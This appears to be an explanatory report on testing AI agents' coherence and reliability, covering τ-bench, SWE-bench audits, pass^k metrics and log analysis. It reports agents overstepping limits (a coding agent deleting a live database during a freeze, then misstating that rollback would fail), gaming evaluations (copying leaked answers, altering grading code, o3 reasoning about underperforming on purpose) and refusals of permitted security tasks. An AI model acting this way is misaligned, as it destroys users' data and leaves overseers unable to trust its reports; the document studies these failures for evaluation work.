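# Testing whether AI agents stay coherent and reliable in real deployment

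## What an agent is and what it means for one to stay coherent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading what they return until the task ends. Companies sell agents that write and run code, answer customers' requests and operate computers. Developers usually test them on fixed sets of tasks and report the share the agent completes. That figure leaves out much of what a user needs to know, such as whether the agent will complete the same task tomorrow, or whether it will still follow an instruction given at the start of a job hours earlier.

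In a well-known example from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze, meaning no changes without his approval, but the agent deleted the live database, with its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier copy would not work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data.

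Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most of the other details come from Lemkin, and some are inconsistent. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* links his eleven warnings in capital letters to code changes during the freeze, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) the same remark follows a complaint about a database of invented people. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" at empty query results is weak evidence of the cause, since it had just been wrong about the rollback. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar case from 2026. According to the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, on April 24 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's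 production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider.

### The parts of an agent

Specialists disagree about what counts as an "agent". In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a workshop of more than 40 experts, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions depend on tool use and others on planning or continual learning. They recommended treating agency as a matter of degree. For testing, knowing an agent's parts is more useful than settling on a definition.

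The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, which determine what it reads and what happens to its output. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a database query, and the environment is whatever those tools act on, such as a code repository or a shop's order records. The context is everything the model reads at a given step, from the operator's instructions to the latest tool result. The agent can draw only on this context and what the model learned in training.

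In SaaStr's account, nearly all of these parts contributed to the Replit failure. The model produced the destructive command. The environment gave no protection, because development work and live customer data shared one database. The scaffold could not enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the context. The context also lacked Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false statement about the rollback. Replit responded with changes outside the model. It separated the two kinds of database, improved its rollback system, added a mode for planning without touching code, and gave the agent the missing documentation. Testing the model alone, even on many programming problems, would have revealed little about the conditions that made the deletion possible.

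### One loop, followed through a refund

A small refund shows how the parts work together. The example simplifies a task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, and keeps its shop, policy and customer. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04.

Before the first step, the context holds the shop's policy, descriptions of the tools, and Davis's message. The policy requires the agent to verify her identity by email address or by name and postcode, so the model first asks her for these details. Her answer is added to the context. The model then writes a call to a lookup tool, and the scaffold runs the call and appends the result, a user ID. The model uses the ID to look up her profile, which lists her orders and payment methods. It then looks up the order itself, which gives the bottle's item number and price and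 shows that the order has arrived. The policy allows returns only on delivered orders.

The policy requires the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes before making it, so the model next summarizes the change and asks for confirmation. After Davis agrees, the model writes the only call that changes the database, with the order number, the item number and the payment method that will receive the refund. The tool sets the order's status to "return requested", the scaffold appends this result, and the model uses it to write a closing message.

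Each output depended on text that earlier steps had put into the context. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studies agents' trajectories, which are the full sequences of reasoning, actions and results in a run. Its unit of analysis is the step, meaning one turn by the agent. The observation is whatever text the next turn depends on, either a tool's result or the customer's reply.

Errors carry forward in the same way. Suppose the model's summary promises the refund to a card that Davis does not have on file. That promise is now in the context alongside the facts from the database, and the next step may build on it. The shop's software would catch this mistake, because it returns an error for any payment method outside the customer's profile. But no tool checks that Davis said yes, so the rule requiring that confirmation, like Lemkin's freeze, holds only as long as the model's outputs conform to it.

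### Benchmarks, judges and ways of counting success

A task benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an agent has solved each one. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the agent on the tasks, records what it does and grades the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual graders: comparison with a known answer, unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended), and LLM judges.

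An LLM judge is a language model that reads an agent's answer or its whole trajectory, usually with a written rubric, and returns a verdict. Judges can assess things that a fixed rule cannot, such as whether an agent explained a fee correctly. But the same judge may grade the same transcript differently on a second reading, so Kirgis and colleagues want the judge's input, rubric and decision logged along with the agent's work. Many benchmarks combine graders. The March 2026 release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is set to score 112 of its 114 retail tasks with both a database check and written assertions for an LLM judge. However, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) points out that only 40 of those tasks contain any assertions.

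*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that comes up throughout the literature on agents, consists of 2,294 real problems that users reported in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and must write a repair. The repair counts if it applies cleanly and every unit and system test for the task then passes.

τ-bench, usually written tau-bench, puts an agent in the position of a customer-service worker with a policy document and database tools, while a second language model plays the customer from a hidden script. An agent passes a task if the final database matches the one that the correct actions would produce and if its messages to the customer contain the required information.

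Agents do not give the same output every time, so a score has to specify how many attempts it covers. The measure pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. With pass@k the question is whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and with pass^k (read "pass hat k") whether all *k* do. If an evaluator runs each task *n* times and *c* of those runs succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate the two quantities as

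$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the symbol E stands for the average over tasks. The fractions count selections: out of all the ways to pick *k* runs from the *n*, how many contain only failures, or only successes. Take a task with 8 successes in 10 runs. Its pass@1 is 80 percent. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs; one pair consists of the two failures and 28 pairs consist of two successes, so pass@2 is 44/45, about 98 percent, and pass^2 is 28/45, about 62 percent.

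The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can check five candidate repairs and keep the one that works cares about pass@5. A shop that handles thousands of refunds a day gets only one attempt at each, so pass^k is closer to its situation. In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61 percent of retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25 percent. Single-attempt scores have since risen substantially. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 82 and 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in each of three domains of the English benchmark. However, these scores are means over three trials, so they do not show how the failures are distributed across tasks.

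### Three senses of coherence

Coherence here means acting consistently with the assigned goal, the constraints and the known facts. It can break down between runs, within a run, or in the material the agent reads.

An agent is coherent across runs if it treats the same task the same way each time. Its wording and the order of harmless lookups may vary, but two customers with the same claim should get the same decision. *Divergent Paths* reports 50 runs of each of 200 τ²-bench tasks with three models. The number of tasks with mixed outcomes, where some runs succeeded and others failed, was 123 for GPT-5-mini, 111 for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 94 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is roughly half of the tasks or more for each model. These counts need careful interpretation because one failure in 50 runs is enough to make a task "mixed", a screening run had already cut the task set from 278 to 200,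 and the simulated customer also varies from run to run.

An agent is coherent within a run if it keeps to its goal, its constraints and the facts from the first step to the last. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows only one exchange call per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first. The GPT-4o agent had this rule in its context but exchanged only one item, after which it could not exchange the other. In another task, the customer wanted wrong addresses corrected on all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. These lapses are abrupt. When an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal over a run, researchers call it goal drift.

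An agent can also comply with the rules without relying on them. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the GPT-4o agent's context, its retail score fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, which suggests that it had relied mostly on common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary, the score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. The benchmark grades the final database and the required information, so an agent that breaks the policy by issuing a refund without asking for confirmation can still pass.

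An agent's context is coherent if its parts do not contradict each other. When they do, the operator may be at fault rather than the agent. Kirgis and colleagues describe benchmarks, scaffolds and model providers that each add instructions, some of which conflict. In one case, instructions about when to decline to answer conflicted with the scaffold's prompts and lowered accuracy. Because no single party writes the whole context, it can take some work to find out what the agent read.

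Yano and colleagues compared their careful Japanese version of the benchmark with one made largely by machine translation. In the machine-translated version, customers gave their names in Japanese script while the database stored them in English, and the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English inputs. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as the agent, an LLM judge attributed failures in 54 of 342 retail trials to faults in the test framework, against 4 in the careful version. These counts depend on the judge, but the gap is large, and a reader who saw only the scores would have blamed the agent for those failures.

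These senses all differ from coherence in decision theory, which means that an agent's preferences obey rules such as transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C).

### Coherent, capable and well-aimed

Coherence overlaps with reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It treats all four as independent of capability, so a weaker system can be dependable within its limits while a stronger one is erratic. Suppose two agents each score 50 percent on a benchmark. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, so its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight runs, is also 50 percent, and an operator can learn which tasks to give it. The other has an even chance on every task, so its pass^8 is about 0.4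 percent, and an operator can't rely on it for any task. An agent that fails every task on every run is also perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero. A low pass^k can therefore come from inability or inconsistency, and distinguishing them requires the success rate on each task.

A coherent agent can still pursue a bad goal, and Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment outside their scope. A shop could instruct its agent to refuse every return, including those that customers have a legal right to make, and the agent might follow that instruction in every run. The bad goal also need not come from the operator. Kirgis and colleagues cite coding agents that altered the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever their actual performance. Such an agent may pursue a passing grade consistently from the first step to the last, and making it more coherent would make it cheat on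 every run instead of only some.

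## What a benchmark score shows and what it leaves open

A benchmark is most informative when an agent does badly on it. If an agent had working tools, clear instructions and enough time but still failed most tasks of the kind a company needs, the company can rule it out without further testing. For example, the GPT-4o agent's low pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was reason enough for a shop not to let it process refunds unsupervised.

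Benchmarks also let outsiders check a developer's claims, because everyone can run the same tasks. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's own coding scaffold and reproduced the score OpenAI had reported on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Outsiders can't check a company's private trial this way, however realistic the trial is.

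Someone who decides to deploy an agent because it scored 80 percent on a leaderboard is making three inferences that the score alone does not establish. Kirgis and colleagues separate them: the score reflects a real capability, the capability carries over to real work, and the agent will use it without causing unacceptable harm. To see where these inferences fail, they read hundreds of published agent logs and compared their findings with reports from organizations that test AI systems.

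### From score to capability

A score has internal validity if high-scoring agents have the capability being tested and low-scoring agents lack it. An agent can score high without the capability by finding the answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that were researching factual questions when they came across the benchmark's own dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. Agents on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, found published solutions online. On SWE-bench, some agents read the later fix in the project's version history. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4 percent, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way.

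Other agents exploit the grader. Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor on top of a coding agent to look for ways to get the highest score without doing the tasks, using only what an agent could see and do in an ordinary run. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, it reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't require any ability to do the tasks. Because the auditor was built to cheat, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary agents cheat or how much of any published score came from cheating. On four of the benchmarks, repeated rounds of auditing and patching cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10 percent. Evaluators still have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated, and their choice also changes estimates of how long a task agents can handle.

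An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent the paper cites for an agent built on GPT-4o.

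Zhu and colleagues use this case to explain task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. The empty-reply agent passes without knowing any rule about airline tickets. Zhu and colleagues also require outcome validity, which means the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Unit tests that accept a wrong repair violate this requirement. Such errors can change rankings as well as scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench, were incorrect.

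The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on these requirements, 17 widely used benchmarks, and known faults. Its items include clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and writing an automatic solver to prove that each task has a solution. Of ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting, which includes statistical uncertainty and baseline scores.

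Flaws in a benchmark can make its scores too high or too low. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers fed to a program but not their arrangement in memory. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

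Faulty setups account for many low scores. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors caused half or more of the failures. Transluce, a research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10 percent just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent. Some models refused to carry out security tasks, and graders recorded the refusals as failures. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty, which implies that it recognized it was being tested. A low score is therefore a reason to rule out an agent only after someone has checked that the test conditions were fair.

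### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The history of SWE-bench shows how hard it is to repair a benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 original problems and keeping 500 that looked sound. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown.

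OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, imported a function by a name that a programmer could only have guessed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests covering three.

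These faults cause graders to reject correct work. Wang and colleagues cite the same audit as evidence that graders accept incorrect work, which is the reverse of what OpenAI reported. The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. A strong model had often failed those problems, so faults are likely to be concentrated there. If the other 362 problems are all sound, about 82 of the 500 are faulty, or 16 percent. That is still well above the estimate of 5 to 10 percent from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes the projects' maintainers had accepted. A maintainer's acceptance is good evidence that the fix is correct, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying tests will grade a different fix correctly.

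OpenAI also found that models remember some of the problems from training, which raises their scores. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. This memory helps most where the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not, so a skilled programmer with no such memory would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

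The company withdrew that recommendation within months. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) were classed as broken. A separate review, with five software engineers per task, classed 249 (34.1 percent) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

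The 80.3 percent score corresponds to about 587 passed tasks. The engineers counted at most 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault, such as a requirement missing from the description, which an agent has to guess correctly or remember. CAIS could reproduce a score on this benchmark because a score can be repeatable even when a third of the tasks are broken.

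### From capability to usefulness

Even if the tests are sound and the agent's repair fixes the bug, the people who run the project may not want it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, mixed with 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers reviewed the patches much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

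The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions, while others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

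Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap appeared to widen over time, but that trend depended on which models METR included. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but it warns against reading a score of 60 percent as the share of real issues that an agent would resolve.

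Quality and resources are both aspects of external validity, meaning whether a capability shown in a test carries over to the setting where people will use it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the text processed, up to 50 million tokens (the small units in which models read and write). An evaluation with a small token budget may therefore reveal little about what the model can do for a user with a large one. Its score is accurate for the model with that budget, but misleading as a measure of the most the model can do.

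A single recurring obstacle can also matter more in use than one would expect from an average score. Web agents get stuck on pop-up windows and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and improving the agents' other skills may not help until someone removes that obstacle. Agents can also make progress that isn't reflected in the score. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote tests for their own code, which was associated with better intermediate results, but almost no agent solved a whole problem.

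### From capability to safe deployment

Two failed runs can both score zero but have very different consequences. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that deletes an entire branch of a code repository. In customer-service logs, they found agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A shop would much prefer an agent that failed just as often but passed the customer to a human when it did.

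A successful run can also contain a step the operator would not accept. For example, web agents have proceeded without getting user input that a policy required. A grader that checks only the finished task will miss this, just as τ-bench misses a refund made without the customer's confirmation.

Some warning signs appear only in the model's reasoning. In one test, o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. In another, it looked for a leaked solution but didn't find one. Neither run's outcome looks unusual. It is unclear whether a model that considers deception and rejects it is more dangerous than one whose reasoning never mentions it, and Wang and colleagues point to research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output. An evaluator would still want to know about both runs before giving such a model access to anything valuable.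 Serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a benchmark of fifty tasks.

### How log analysis works

Kirgis and colleagues propose log analysis as the remedy, meaning the systematic recording and study of a run's inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the tools, the scaffold's configuration and all the instructions. The execution record contains each model output, tool call, result and error message. The outputs include the final submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grading.

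They recommend first choosing which inference to test, because this determines which errors matter most. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. The search should be broad, because deletions are rare and easy to confirm, so a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, while a missed case could be disastrous. If the aim is instead to estimate how often agents cheat, or to test whether a habit predicts success, false alarms distort the answer as much as misses do.

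The second principle is to check that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. A reader needs an agent's full instructions to judge whether it cheated, because looking something up online is cheating only if the task ruled it out. An evaluator needs the outcome of each task to relate a behavior to success. Missing information often prevents an analysis from starting.

Under the third principle, which concerns labels, the evaluator begins with a broad question, reads transcripts, and gradually narrows the question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behavior is present. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, where models had scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the failed runs and saw agents refuse steps as too dangerous or stop halfway. They then searched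 all the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which turned up a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many different ways, so they needed a more capable method, such as an LLM judge. The paper also suggests looking first at successful runs that are suspiciously short, runs that came close to a limit on steps, and agents that solve hard tasks while failing easy ones.

An LLM judge that applies the rubric needs checking against people. Human annotators label a sample of logs, preferably ones that nobody used while writing the rubric, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels with two measures:

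$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all true cases}}$$

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. For the database search, recall is the figure to protect.

Finally, the evaluator relates the labels to outcomes, starting with how common the behavior is among successes and among failures. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score. The evaluator then computes a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the behavior divided by the success rate of runs without it. If 30 percent of runs with a tool error succeed and 60 percent of the others do, the ratio is 0.5. That doesn't prove that tool errors halve the success rate, since harder tasks may cause both more errors and more failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend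 statistical controls for task and model, and advise against causal claims without an experiment.

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using logs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To check whether the benchmark was underestimating the agents, they first looked for tasks with success rates below 5 percent and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to develop a rubric for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

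For each failed run, a judge read the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key. It first checked whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored what the customer wanted. If the agent had done neither, the judge looked for a fault in the benchmark, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy or the database, or a request with several reasonable readings. It attributed the failure to the benchmark only if such a fault was the best explanation. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

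A review of the benchmark's 50 tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. For example, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the original benchmark had understated the agents' measured consistency by about half.

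The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks. This raises a concern about circularity, because the search started from tasks with very low scores, and removing low-scoring tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. The best reply is that a team at Amazon AGI had already reviewed the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon review only after finishing their own, so that much overlap would be hard to explain if the faults were not real.

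The corrected figure of 40.0 percent accounts for faults that lower scores but not for those that raise them. The rubric applied only to failed runs, so it could not reveal tasks that agents pass too easily, such as impossible requests. Zhu and colleagues found that an empty reply would satisfy these requests, which make up 19 of the original 50 tasks.

The same study provides a check on the judges. The table compares each reviewer's flags with the researchers' manual list of 25 faulty tasks.

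| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the manual list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI team | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

GPT-5 works well as a first screen, since a person who reads only the 35 tasks it flagged will find 23 of the 25 faulty ones. But it is a poor way to measure how common faulty tasks are, because it would put their share at 70 percent instead of 50. The comparison may also slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because their rubric came from logs of the same tasks, while the third principle recommends testing on fresh material.

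Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score on the corrected tasks would predict good customer service. Real customers will press an agent to make exceptions, and in 13 of the 25 sound tasks the simulated customer has instructions to do so. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted a credit, refund or upgrade against the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

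Pass^5 counts a run with an improper refund as a failure, because the refund leaves the database in the wrong state. But it counts an unfinished booking the same way, and an airline with many insistent customers would find an agent that grants improper refunds very different from one that leaves bookings unfinished. The researchers expect some models to do catastrophically badly with such customers. Thirteen tasks are too few to support a prediction that strong, but they do show that two agents with similar scores can fail in different ways.

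### Objections to log analysis

Many of these problems are faults in benchmarks, so one response is to build better benchmarks. The checklist and the auditing tool both help with that, and unlike reading logs, they can catch a fault before anyone spends money on runs. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the history of SWE-bench supports them. OpenAI had experts screen the problems for SWE-bench Verified and still found serious faults later, and the replacement it recommended turned out to have a similar problem. The company found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro partly by using model attempts and failure traces. Even with a better benchmark, evaluators would still need to know how the agent itself fails.

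A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, which depends on whether the route it took in the test will be available there. For example, an agent that copies a fix from a project's later history can't do the same for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Evaluators can tell which route the agent took only by reading its log. Some argue that outcomes are what matter, and that an agent which succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. This is sometimes right, as when a programmer needs a bug fixed and the agent finds an existing fix online.

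The most serious objection is that judges make mistakes too, so evaluators must also evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognizing a particular behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but in their own study GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. Human labels are imperfect too, since the Kirgis team's list and the Amazon team's disagree on 9 of the 50 tasks. The Kirgis team also argues that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. This will often be true when nobody has read any logs, but less often once the main faults are known.

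Evaluators can have a model filter the material and people read what it selects. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro this way, engineers reviewed the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged. The other 445 did not get this review, so any faults the filter missed in them remain uncounted.

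## Repeating and perturbing the same task

Evaluators can read a log to learn why one run failed, but they have to run the task again to learn whether the result would repeat. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five repeats of each of 87 tasks with a Claude Sonnet model. The agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. On a leaderboard built from single runs, a success on one of the other 12 would look the same as a success on a task the agent solved every time.

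Repeating an identical task is also the least demanding of these tests. In deployment, customers phrase the same request differently, tools time out, and a software update can change a database's date format. Rabanser and colleagues combined repeats with tests for all three.

### The procedure

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, is a set of questions that people usually answer correctly but that take several steps of web browsing, file reading and reasoning. The study uses 165 of them. The second is τ-bench's airline domain, limited to the 26 tasks that the Amazon AGI team had not flagged as faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in five of those 26, so a few wrong answer keys probably remain.

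Each agent first attempts every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which means the model always picks its most probable next token. Results still vary a little, because rounding errors depend on how busy the provider's servers are. Users can't set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the researchers ran those on their providers' default settings.

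The researchers then change one condition at a time. For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrites each task's instructions in five ways that imitate how people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For the fault test, software wrapped around the tools injects a fault into each call with probability 0.2. The most common faults are timeouts (30 percent), server errors (25 percent) and refusals for too many requests (20 percent). For the format test, the software reformats data without changing its meaning, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

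When a run ends, the agent rates its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also acts as a judge, checking the whole trajectory for broken rules. On τ-bench, violations include refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, and changing a booking without the customer's request or consent. The study covers ordinary variation and accidents, but not deliberate attacks.

### From runs to scores

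Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency starts from the share of a task's runs that succeed, written $\hat p$. The score for that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

and the metric is the average of these scores over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and it would score 0 if exactly half succeeded. With five runs, only three values are possible: 1 for a unanimous result, 0.36 for a four-to-one split and 0.04 for three to two.

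Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs of the same task. Half of the measure compares the mix of actions, and the other half compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, looks up the order and issues a refund in one run, then swaps the two lookups in another. The mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

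Resource consistency falls as cost, time and the number of calls become more variable. It equals $\exp(-\overline{\text{CV}})$, where $\overline{\text{CV}}$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the kinds of resource. The consistency score $\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}}$ is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

Each robustness metric is a ratio of success rates, with and without the disturbance:

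$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent when they are paraphrased has a ratio of 0.75. The robustness score $\mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}$ averages the ratios for faults, format changes and paraphrases.

Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence $c_i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Calibration compares average confidence with the actual success rate within groups of similarly confident runs. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give a user no idea which answers to check. The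 dimension's score is based on the Brier score, which reflects both properties:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Violations of low, medium and high severity are scored 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a run with several violations gets the score of its worst one. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst failures are rare, and an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. They want operators to treat safety as a hard constraint.

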